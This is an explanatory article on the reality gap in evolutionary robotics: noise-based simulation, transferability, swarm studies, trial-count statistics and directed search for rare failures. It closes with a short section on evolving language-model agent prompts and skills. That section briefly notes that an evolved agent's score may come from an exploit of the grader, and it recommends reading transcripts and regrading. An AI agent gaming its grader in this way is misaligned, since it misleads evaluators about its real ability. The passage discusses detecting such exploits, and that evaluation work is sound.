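Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the physical world the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys its many sources. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and use simple formulas for friction and contact. They rarely model batteries, although hard acceleration lowers the voltage and so weakens the motors.

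Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which lies between two environments, from the performance gap, which belongs to a particular controller:

performance gap = | average score in simulation − average score in reality |

The performance gap between simulation and reality shows how far to trust the simulated scores, but the real-world score matters to someone who wants to use the robot. A controller that does nothing useful in either setting has a gap of zero. A large gap isn't always bad, since some robots do better in reality than in simulation.

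Evolved controllers can fail in reality even if the simulator has no bugs. Suppose simulated robots slide along walls, while real ones get stuck against them. A controller that finds its way by pressing against the walls will score well only in the simulator. Evolution tends to keep such habits because only the simulated score counts. This is overfitting, the same problem that makes a machine-learning model do better on its training data than on new data. A post-evaluation on new simulated episodes doesn't reveal it, because the walls are just as slippery in those episodes.

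### Noise on whatever the behaviour should not rely on

In the mid-1990s, the usual remedy was to build a simulator carefully, check it against measurements from the real robot and add the right amount of noise. Jakobi (1997) proposed in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a crude simulator would be enough if the designer put the noise in the right places.

The designer first lists the few facts about the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulation is filler that makes the program complete. The designer changes the filler at random from one episode to the next. A controller that relies on it will succeed in some episodes and fail in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore it. The designer also varies the modelled facts slightly between episodes, which favours controllers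 that tolerate errors in the model.

Jakobi tried this on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The simulation was about 300 lines of code and modelled only straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall.

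The simulation's main inaccuracy was behind the robot, where it had a solid wall but a real maze has the corridor the robot has just left. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some episodes, low in others and completely random in others. He also varied the robot's starting angle, the width and length of the corridor and the length of the lit section.

The run took about four hours and simulated more than 17 months of robot time. Jakobi then put one evolved network into the real robot and ran it 60 times, 20 times in each of three corridor widths. The robot turned the correct way every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, and the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm.

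The noise level has to change between episodes. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues made the simulation noisier than the real robot and kept the noise at the same level in every episode. The controllers evolved to use the extra noise and failed badly on the real robot.

A year later, Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* applied the method to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. Jakobi modelled only proper walking. Simulating everything that could happen when the legs clashed or the belly dragged on the ground would have been very hard, and a controller that walked properly would never get into those situations. He reports that the evolved behaviour transferred perfectly, but he judged success by whether the robot reliably did its task, which he admits can be somewhat subjective.

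The method has two drawbacks. If the designer adds too much variation, no reliable controller evolves. The designer also has to decide in advance what the behaviour may rely on, which rules out good solutions that use something else.

Researchers can use the same idea to test a finished controller, however it evolved. They list the things its behaviour should not depend on, vary each one over a plausible range and look for a drop in performance. For the e-puck champions, the list might include the exact speed of each wheel, the level of sensor noise and the delay between sensing and moving.

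### Using a few real trials to predict the rest

In Jakobi's method, the designer has to judge which parts of the simulator to trust. In the early 2010s, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which uses a few trials on the real robot to find this out. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the approach's purpose as making the algorithm aware of the simulation's limits.

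Evolution runs mainly in simulation. From time to time, the researchers run a few candidates on the physical robot and measure how much their behaviour differs from the simulation. A statistical model uses these results to estimate the difference for candidates that have never run on the robot. The algorithm then selects for a high simulated score and a small estimated difference, favouring candidates that no other candidate beats on both. For example, a gait that covers 1.1 m in simulation and transfers moderately well to the robot is beaten by one that covers 1.2 m and transfers better. A gait that covers 1.3 m but transfers badly survives for now, because no other gait goes as far.

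*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) gives results for a four-legged robot:

| Method | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 1.29 m | 0.41 m |
| Transferability approach | 1.19 m | 1.09 m |

The researchers gave up 10 cm in simulation and gained 68 cm in reality, so anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the wrong controller. Ligot and Birattari, whose work is discussed below, use the term "rank inversion" for cases where one controller beats another in simulation but loses to it on real robots.

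This approach requires a working robot throughout evolution, and the model's estimates are unreliable for candidates unlike those already tried. The real trials also influence which controllers survive, so the winner must be tested in new real trials before anyone reports its performance, just as a champion must be tested in new episodes.

Real trials can also filter designs. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes how researchers designed robots made of living tissue. Designs first had to keep working in simulation when noise disturbed their control systems. The researchers then measured how designs performed in reality and used the results to constrain later simulated designs.

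### When the ranking disappears

One evolved controller that works both in simulation and on a real robot doesn't show how often evolved controllers do so. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested nine neuroevolution methods on swarms of 20 real e-pucks. As far as they knew, they were the first to compare such methods on several missions with real robots. The simplest method, EvoStick, just copies and mutates the best networks. The others were versions of CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT, which are well-known and more sophisticated search algorithms.

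The robots had five missions: gathering on one of two black patches, gathering at a home area, carrying imaginary food to a nest, crowding into a shelter, and passing through a gate in the right direction. Hasselmann and colleagues ran each method ten times on each mission, which produced 450 evolved controllers. Each run used 200,000 simulated trials of two or three minutes. A single run on a real swarm would have taken nine to fourteen months of continuous driving.

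They also tested two baselines. In the random walk, a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. The other baseline, Chocolate, is a modular design method that builds a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or heading for a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as detecting a black floor.

In simulation, all nine neuroevolution methods clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, they did only marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate's performance dropped much less, and it did significantly better than all nine. The few differences between the neuroevolution methods in simulation also disappeared on the robots, so the simulation ranking had no practical value.

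Recordings of the robots' paths suggest why. The real robots tended to clump together, mostly against the walls, probably because the simulator underestimated friction. In simulation, the robots often moved in orderly circles, but some real ones followed squashed, irregular paths. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the robots, which the simulator treated as identical.

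They argue that the neuroevolution methods had overfitted the simulator, because the random walk performed about equally well in simulation and reality. Nobody had optimised the random walk, so it could not have overfitted, and its stable score suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random walk makes no use of the floor, the light or the positions of other robots. Chocolate's controllers do use them, so their smaller drop in performance is better evidence. Chocolate has only a dozen building blocks, which give it far fewer ways to exploit the details of a simulator than a network whose connections can take any strength. It comes from the same laboratory as the study, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

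All the methods used noise and random starting positions, but the study was not a full test of Jakobi's proposal. Ligot and Birattari (2022) report in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* that the simulator drew new sensor and wheel errors at each step, but kept their general level the same in every episode. Jakobi had warned against relying on this kind of noise. Giving each simulated robot slightly different wheels in every episode would have been closer to his method and might have prevented some of the irregular paths.

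### Can a second simulator stand in for reality?

Real trials are slow, so Ligot and Birattari asked whether a simulator other than the one used for evolution could predict the results. They call this second simulator a pseudo-reality and use it only to test the finished controller. A controller that does well in both simulators is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of either.

A pseudo-reality can be very easy to make. Ligot and Birattari made one by running the same program with different noise settings. They tripled the wheel noise, increased the largest error in a light reading from 0.05 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the chance that a robot fails to locate a neighbour from 85% to 90%. They had found these settings by trial and error in earlier work, while trying to reproduce a known rank inversion in which EvoStick had beaten a modular method in simulation but lost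 to it on real robots. In a second version of the test, the program drew the noise settings at random for each controller.

They applied these tests to 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all of which had already run on real e-pucks. Some were evolved networks, some came from modular methods such as Chocolate, and human designers had made the rest. The measure of accuracy was the squared relative error:

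error = ((predicted score − real score) ÷ real score)²

If the simulator predicts that a swarm will fetch 12 objects and the real swarm fetches 10, the error is (2 ÷ 10)², or 0.04. If the prediction is 20, the error is 1. The square root of the median error is the typical difference between the predicted and real scores, as a share of the real score.

Ligot and Birattari also compared 43,520 pairs of controllers from the same study and counted how often each test correctly predicted which of the two did better in reality.

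| Test | Median error | Typical miss | Better controller named, all pairs | Pairs from different families | Pairs from the same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator used for design | 1.0 | 100% | 47% | 51% | 45% |
| Second simulator, fixed settings | 0.26 | 51% | 54% | 67% | 46% |
| Second simulator, random settings | 0.41 | 64% | 51% | 60% | 45% |

The design simulator was about as good as a coin toss at choosing between two controllers. The second simulator predicted scores much better, but it helped with the choice only when the two controllers came from different families (evolved networks, modular controllers or human designs). It would have been almost no help in choosing between two evolved networks.

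These percentages probably understate how well the tests work, because most controllers had run only once on real robots, and the controller that scored higher in a single trial wasn't always better. The tests would still have to improve a great deal before anyone could use them to pick a champion.

The errors for evolved networks alone were much larger. The design simulator's median error was almost 26, meaning it typically predicted about six times the real score. With the fixed second simulator, the median fell to 1. For modular controllers, all the tests had median errors of about 0.1, so the second simulator made little difference. The second simulator is therefore mainly useful as a warning. If an evolved controller scores 80 in the first simulator and 20 in the second, the researcher has good reason not to trust the first score.

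Testing in several versions of the second simulator helps a little. When Ligot and Birattari took the median score from 50 random settings instead of a single score, the median error fell from 0.41 to about 0.30. They found no significant difference between using ten settings and more, so ten are probably enough for a routine check.

Ligot and Birattari tested whether controllers that evolve in the second simulator, which gave better predictions, also work better in reality. They used EvoStick and Chocolate on two missions, with ten runs for each combination of method, mission and simulator. EvoStick's controllers lost 81% of their simulated score on real robots when they had evolved in the usual simulator, and 86% when they had evolved in the second. Chocolate's lost 29% and 25%. The second simulator apparently predicted better because the controllers hadn't evolved in it, not because it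 was more realistic. This is the strongest evidence in either study for the overfitting explanation. It also means that a second simulator loses much of its value as a test once researchers start evolving controllers in it.

### Successful transfers and the position in 2026

Evolved swarms can work outside the laboratory. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, evolved controllers for boats 60 cm long and tested them on open water in Lisbon. Their two-dimensional simulator left out the physics of water, but they based the simulated boats' movements on measurements from a real boat. They also varied the simulated boats' maximum speed and other properties from episode to episode, much as Jakobi recommended.

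For each of four tasks, researchers carried out ten runs, tested each candidate in 100 simulated trials, and chose the three best controllers. They then tested these controllers on eight real boats in winds of 15 to 40 km per hour. The boats drifted twice as fast as in the simulation.

All three controllers for reaching a series of points worked about as well as in simulation. Gathering into one group also transferred fairly well, though one controller did worse than expected and another did better. In the patrolling task, Duarte and colleagues tested only the best controller. It covered more of the area than in simulation because some of the real boats were faster than the simulated ones. When the researchers removed four of the eight boats during a patrol, coverage fell roughly in proportion, and it rose again when they added two.

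The fourth task was to spread out until each boat was 20 m from its nearest neighbour. In simulation, all three controllers came within about a metre of that distance. On the water, one was off by 2 m and the others were considerably worse. The boats held their positions by circling slowly, and the real boats made larger circles than the simulated ones. The simulated scores did not indicate which controller would perform best on the water, so it was useful to test three there instead of one. Each controller had at most three trials per task, so these results show that transfer is possible but provide little evidence of how reliable it is.

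Several things could explain why the boats did better than the e-pucks. The boats had no walls to get stuck against, they knew their positions from satellite navigation, and their simulator varied more between episodes. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

Results vary even among e-pucks. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) compared EvoStick with Chocolate and a third method on four missions, again with 20 robots and ten runs of each method. All three methods did worse on real robots than in simulation, but EvoStick did about as well as Chocolate in three missions and clearly worse only in the other. Each EvoStick run used 10,000 simulated trials instead of 200,000. Shorter runs give evolution less opportunity to overfit, which may explain why the results differed, though the missions were also different. Hasselmann and colleagues had suggested stopping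 evolution early as a possible remedy.

In robotics more widely, moving controllers from simulation to reality has become routine for some tasks. Aljalbout and colleagues describe four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that have beaten human champions in races, all trained in simulation. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once. A common technique, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's properties during training, much as Jakobi proposed. Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that evolved controllers now transfer equally well. Contact between objects, soft materials and realistic camera images remain difficult to simulate.

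Evolved controllers can fail in a second simulator, before they reach a real robot. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) took two controllers that had evolved to signal to each other in a flat simulator and, without evolving them further, ran them in a three-dimensional one with friction and inertia. These controllers are different from the e-puck champions in his other study. He had to correct the way the networks' outputs drove the wheels, and he adjusted one robot's hunger input. Even then, in 30 tests from different starting positions, one robot reached the food once and the other never did.

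A robot had to come within 8 cm of the food to pass a test, but the networks' hunger input, which rises as a robot approaches the food, shows how close each one got. The first robot came within 9 cm in seven more tests, so it could often find the food but rarely got close enough to pass. The second usually stayed more than half a metre away.

Montes-Gonzalez then tried giving the receiver of a signal the direction of the sender. The second robot got closer to the food in seven tests and ended slightly further away in four, but it still never reached the food. He suggests that the robot could respond to the signal but could not navigate well enough under the new physics to use it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single pair of controllers. The study also gives no success rate for the same pair in the original simulator, so we cannot tell how much of the failure came from the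 move to the new physics.

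## How many episodes, viewings and runs are enough

One of the signalling robots that were transferred to a three-dimensional simulator missed the food in all 30 tests, which is plenty of evidence that it doesn't work there. Thirty successes would have been weaker evidence that it does, because a robot that fails in one episode out of 20 on average still has about a one in five chance of succeeding in all 30. The relevant count is episodes when judging a controller, viewings when looking for a fault in its behaviour, and runs when judging a method.

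### One controller and its failure rate

Suppose that a controller fails in a share p of episodes and that the episodes are independent. The chance of n episodes without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. At some value of p it reaches 5%. A controller with a higher failure rate than that would produce n clean episodes less than one time in twenty, so a researcher who sees n clean episodes can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper bound:

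p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A good shortcut is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It overestimates slightly for small n, giving 30% instead of 26% for ten episodes.

If there are failures, the bound is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

| Episodes | Upper bound with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
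| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 20% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than 5% of the time, a researcher needs 59 episodes with no failures, 93 with one failure or 124 with two. For a fixed number of episodes, one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by about half, and two roughly double it.

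The researcher has to define failure before the test. In the e-puck experiment, both robots of the food-signal pair reached the food in 86 of 100 episodes. If failure means that at least one robot doesn't reach the food, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 21%. If it means that neither does, the bound could be much lower.

Published intervals are often a little wider than these bounds because they are two-sided, allowing for error in both directions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%, compared with 13.9% from the formula above. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists two-sided intervals for ten trials, calculated with the Wilson approximation. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate of 72% to 100%, nine with 60% to 98%, and eight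 with 49% to 94%. The intervals for eight and ten successes overlap a good deal, so a difference of two successes in ten is weak evidence that one controller is better.

For an average score over n episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between episodes. With s = 0.25, 100 episodes give a margin of about 0.05, and halving that margin takes 400 episodes.

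All these calculations assume that episodes are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, deliberately breaks this assumption. Its robots do one job after another without a reset, so a part dropped in the first job may still be in the way in the third. Treating the jobs as independent would make the results look more certain than they are, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating each whole sequence as one observation or correcting for the dependence. The same problem arises if an evolved robot starts each episode where the last one ended, or if a physical robot's battery runs down during testing.

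### What robot researchers do and recommend

Tests on real robots are usually smaller than these figures suggest. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, covers 113 papers on methods. Of these, 89 report experiments on real robots, and 19 of those 89 never give the number of trials. Among papers that give the number of trials per task or condition, ten is the most common. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also finds that studies typically run 10 to 20 trials and don't report confidence intervals.

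Recent papers recommend about 100 trials to measure one success rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten episodes per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It therefore reports averages over many tasks, and recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 100 real trials per success rate because the margin is then at most 10 points.

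Comparing two controllers takes more trials than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each controller. That many trials give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while 100 of each would give only about a one in three chance. *RoboLab* recommends 100 episodes per task even for detecting differences below 10 percentage points, which looks like too few for a single task.

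Testing both controllers from the same starting situations reduces the number of trials needed. Only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the controllers disagree on 30% of starts. The 30% is an assumption, since the literature doesn't report such figures, and nobody has yet tried the proposed protocol. On real robots, comparing two controllers on three tasks, including tests with unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at a minute each, not counting repairs and scoring.

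In a simulator, matching costs nothing, because the program can replay the same random seeds, as Montes-Gonzalez did in his signal tests.

### How many episodes to watch

The same reasoning applies to the number of viewings. If a fault appears in a fraction q of episodes, someone who watches n episodes drawn at random sees it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 6 viewings | Viewings for a 95% chance |
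|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 5 |
| 20% | 74% | 14 |
| 10% | 47% | 29 |
| 5% | 26% | 59 |
| 1% | 6% | 299 |

A handful of viewings is enough to catch a robot that flies away every time, but will usually miss a fault that appears in one episode out of 20. Also watching the highest- and lowest-scoring episodes helps if the fault affects the score; otherwise, those two are no more likely to show it than any others.

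The formula assumes that the viewer recognises the fault whenever it appears. A viewer who notices a 5% fault only half the time catches it in only 2.5% of viewings on average, and so needs 119 viewings instead of 59. This is another reason to write down beforehand what would count as cheating.

Watching 59 one-minute episodes takes about an hour. For faults that show up in a robot's path, 100 small trajectory plots work better. They take a few minutes to look through and have a 99% chance of including a fault that occurs in 5% of episodes.

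The same formula applies to runs. If one run in five produces an exploit, a researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing one has to look at the champions of 14 runs.

### How many runs to compare methods

Two things make a champion's average score vary. Runs of the same method produce champions of different quality, and the test of each champion adds some noise. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate the two and use a standard formula for the number of runs per method:

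N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

Here Δ is the true difference the researcher wants to detect, τ is the standard deviation of true performance between runs, and σ is the standard deviation of the test noise. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zeng and colleagues developed their analysis for language-model agents, where detecting a typical published difference required between 5 and 23 runs per method. The same formula applies to robots.

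For example, suppose that the champions' true performances vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that each champion's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 test episodes per champion, the test noise is 0.25/√100 = 0.025. To detect a difference of 0.05 between two methods:

N = 2 × (2.8/0.05)² × (0.0025 + 0.000625) = 19.6

The researcher needs 20 runs of each method. With only ten test episodes per champion, the number rises to 55. With 1,000 episodes it falls to 17, and even a perfect measurement of every champion would leave it at 16. Beyond a hundred or so episodes, extra testing can't make up for too few runs.

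The required number also grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a difference of 0.025 in the same example takes four times as many runs, or 79 per method. When N is below about ten, the formula gives slightly too few runs, and adding one or two corrects for this.

The researcher has to estimate the variation between runs from earlier work or a pilot experiment, and small pilots give poor estimates. Montes-Gonzalez's three network-only champions had average scores with a standard deviation of 0.013, which already includes the test noise. If such averages follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could lie between about 0.007 and 0.08. Even at 0.08, the formula gives only two or three runs as the number needed to detect the gap of 0.225 between his two kinds of controller, but a much smaller gap would have been impossible to judge from the same three runs.

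Estimating how often a method produces a trait takes many more runs. Two of those three runs evolved a useful signal, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the true frequency. If the true frequency were 9%, there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more successes in three runs, and if it were 99%, there would be the same chance of two or fewer. With 20 successes in 30 runs, the interval would be 47% to 83%.

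Two of three runs also evolved a signal in Montes-Gonzalez's larger arena, and he infers that a harder task does not make communication more frequent. But his data can't exclude a large increase, because even if nine out of ten runs in the larger arena produced signalling, a sample of three would contain two or fewer that signalled 27% of the time.

### Several champions, and stopping when the results look good

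The 59-episode rule assumes that the researcher tests one controller. Suppose instead that the researcher tests ten champions on 59 episodes each and reports one with no failures. If every champion fails 5% of the time, each has only a 4.8% chance of a clean test, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten will have a clean test. This is selection bias again, and a new test of the chosen champion removes it. Alternatively, the researcher can divide the 5% error rate by the number of champions (the Bonferroni correction). With ten champions, each then needs 104 clean episodes instead of 59 to support the claim that it fails less than 5% of the time.

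Adding episodes after a disappointing result causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher plans 59 episodes, sees one failure, extends the test to 93, sees a second and extends it to 124. Each test length is correct if the researcher chose it in advance. But a controller that fails 5% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages, nearly twice the intended error rate of 5%, and more extensions would raise it further. Planning three checks and allowing each a third of the intended error rate would keep the error under control, but passing the first check would then require 80 episodes without a failure.

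*AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking several robot controllers, notes that stopping early without a correction raises the false positive rate and underlies many common forms of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result). Sequential tests include this correction, so researchers can check the results after every trial.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, called STEP, for comparing two controllers when each trial ends in success or failure. The researcher chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials. STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials and calculates how far apart the two success counts must be at each point to justify stopping. In a towel-folding task, two controllers succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 real trials each. STEP would have declared the second one better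 after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum. In another task, success rates of 59% and 68% over 100 trials each were too close for any of the sequential tests to reach a decision.

STEP works only with success and failure, while most fitness functions give partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets. The researcher starts with 1 unit of evidence and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

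1 + ξ × (score of new controller − score of old controller)

where ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the program sets before the scores come in. If the new controller is no better, the bets don't pay on average, and the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20 and conclude, with an error rate of 5%, that the new controller is better. For example, if ξ is 0.5 and the new controller scores 0.8 against 0.4 every time, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and the total passes 20 after 17 pairs.

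Partial credit speeds up the decision. On existing data from five real-robot tasks, a fixed plan took 500 trials. STEP, which counts only success and failure, used 376 and reached a decision on two tasks. N-SCORE, which counts partial credit, used 286 and reached a decision on four. However, partial credit measures something slightly different from success. A controller that usually completes most of a task but never finishes could win on partial credit and still be useless.

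Sequential tests still require independent observations, so a researcher using one to compare two evolutionary methods has to treat the champion of each new run as one observation. Because a run can take hours, stopping early could save far more time here than it does when comparing two finished controllers.

### Finding rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare but serious. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. A fast simulator can run these in a few hours, but 30,000 one-minute trials on a real robot would take three weeks of continuous operation.

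Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied five agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's entire training took. A researcher who ran a normal number of test episodes would probably have concluded that it never fell.

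Their alternative searches for the situations most likely to cause a failure. Since the finished agent hardly ever fails, they trained a neural network on records of earlier, weaker versions, which fell much more often. The network learned to predict how likely the agent was to fall from its starting posture. The search program then drew many random postures, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell.

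In the median case, this search found a fall in 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. On a simulated driving task, it found a crash in 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Including the time to train the predictor, the search for a fall took about 76 minutes instead of 77 hours.

A failure found this way doesn't show how often the agent fails in normal use, because the search chose difficult starts. To estimate the rate, a researcher can test difficult starts more often than they normally occur and then give those results less weight. Suppose one kind of start makes up 1% of normal episodes but 50% of the tests. Each failure from such a start then counts as 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, of a failure. If 1,000 tests produce 100 failures, all from those starts, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2%. With this kind of weighting, Uesato and colleagues could estimate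 the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

The method also helped in choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, 36 never fell in random testing, so random testing couldn't rank them. The directed method found failures in the weaker ones and selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

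The method's main weakness is that it assumes the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors. A simpler version, which replays starts that caused failures in training, has the same weakness. It often worked well, but one of the humanoid agents had learned to handle all of those starts and still fell when started from others. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove there are none.

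This approach suits evolved controllers because the evolutionary algorithm has already produced and tested thousands of weaker ancestors. If the score gives partial credit, an even simpler option is to evolve starting situations in which the champion scores badly.

Later work has applied directed search to other kinds of difficulty. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a program that makes small changes to an object's shape until a robot fails to handle it. The program found severe failures that standard tests had missed, and some of the shapes also caused trouble in tests on real robots. To map the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, first spread 20,000 simulated tests evenly over conditions such as an object's weight and friction, then placed 10,000 more where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%. One robot arm succeeded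 in 33% of tests in the first stage and 64% in the second, but neither figure measures how often it would succeed in a factory, where conditions occur in different proportions.

*Where World Models Break* (2026), a study of failures in programs that predict how an environment will change, found that standard search methods remained competitive with more elaborate ones when there were only a few simple conditions to vary. An e-puck episode has few starting values, mainly the positions of the robots and the food, so a standard search is a sensible first choice.

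### What no number of episodes can show

A bound on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as its average over a specified distribution of environments. The confidence interval covers uncertainty about that average, so it does not apply if the real environments come from a different distribution.

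Success rates in simulation and on a real robot can differ greatly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real trials of the same task. A 95% interval for the simulated success rate runs from about 6% to 24%, far below the 94% measured on the real robot. A thousand more simulated trials would have narrowed that interval without moving it closer to the real rate.

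Kim reports an even larger gap in the other direction. A large pretrained robot controller succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a standard benchmark but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in a different simulator. This result needs independent confirmation, because the industrial scenarios came from Kim's own company, and all seven learned controllers scored zero on them while a hand-written program scored 100%. A mismatch in how the test connects to learned controllers could explain those scores as easily as a real weakness in the controllers.

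If the flying robot from the Tsukuba case completed 299 simulated episodes without a failure, the 1% bound on its failure rate would apply only to that simulator. Real trials are the only direct evidence of real-world performance, and simulated trials can replace few of them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that corrects simulated results using matched real trials. The method needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when the two sets of results agree closely, but no fewer when they are unrelated.

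### A sample test budget

Suppose a team has a simulator as fast as the one in the e-puck experiment, which runs about two one-minute episodes per second and takes six hours per evolutionary run. The team wants to claim that its new method beats an older one by at least 0.05, with the variation assumed in the worked example, and that its best controller fails less than 5% of the time on real robots.

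| Step | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Evolve controllers with both methods | 20 runs of each | 10 days of computing |
| Choose each run's champion from ten finalists | 12 new episodes per finalist | 40 minutes of computing |
| Compare the methods | 100 new episodes for each of 40 champions | 33 minutes of computing |
| Look for exploits in every run | 6 episodes per champion | 4 hours of watching |
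| Test the best champion's failure rate in simulation | 299 new episodes | 3 minutes of computing |
| Look for rarer faults in that champion | 59 episodes drawn at random | 1 hour of watching |
| Check which inputs it uses | 100 episodes with an input off, 100 with it scrambled | 2 minutes of computing |
| Search for difficult starting situations | 2,000 episodes | 17 minutes of computing |
| Test it in a second simulator | 100 episodes in each of ten noise settings | At least 8 minutes of computing |
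| Test it on real robots | 59 trials | 2 hours, with a minute to reset after each |

Evolution takes nearly all the computing time, so a team that needs only one working robot can save most of that time by skipping the comparison and still testing the champion. A team that makes claims only about methods in simulation can skip the trials on real robots. If a team has time for only ten real trials and all of them succeed, it can still report the result, along with the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is 26%.

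The team should fix the 59 real trials in advance and choose the starting situations at random from those the robot will meet in use. If one trial fails, the team should publish the resulting upper bound on the failure rate, 7.8%. Adding trials until the bound drops below 5% would bring back the stopping problem, unless the team had planned a sequential test from the start.

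## Checking evolved programs and language-model agents

Researchers now use the loop that evolves robot controllers to evolve text and computer code as well. A language model can work as an agent, carrying out a task step by step by running commands, searching documents or editing files. Its behaviour depends partly on material outside the model, including the prompt that gives its instructions, written advice known as skills, memories of earlier tasks, and the harness. The harness is the code that connects the model to its tools and controls what information it receives. Researchers can evolve all this material without changing the model.

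SkillOpt-Lite, for example, edits a document of advice for an agent working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The agent attempts 12 training tasks, and a language model reads the records and proposes one change to the document. The agent then attempts 18 other tasks once each, and the program keeps the change if the score rises. It repeats this for three rounds. The method uses deliberate edits instead of random mutations and keeps a single champion instead of a population, but the champion's score can still come from luck or an exploit. An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

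Researchers can check evolved programs and language-model agents by reading the evolved text or code and transcripts of what the agent did, since there is usually no video of a moving body to watch. They can also fix the program that grades the answers and then score everything again.

### Scores that fall on repetition

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, evolved pipelines in which small language models write Python code, run it and try to fix the errors. The 20 pipelines in each generation were scored on 25 problems. McAndrews then tested the best pipelines on all 164 problems in the benchmark. The strongest solved 106 in a single test but averaged 98.2 over five tests.

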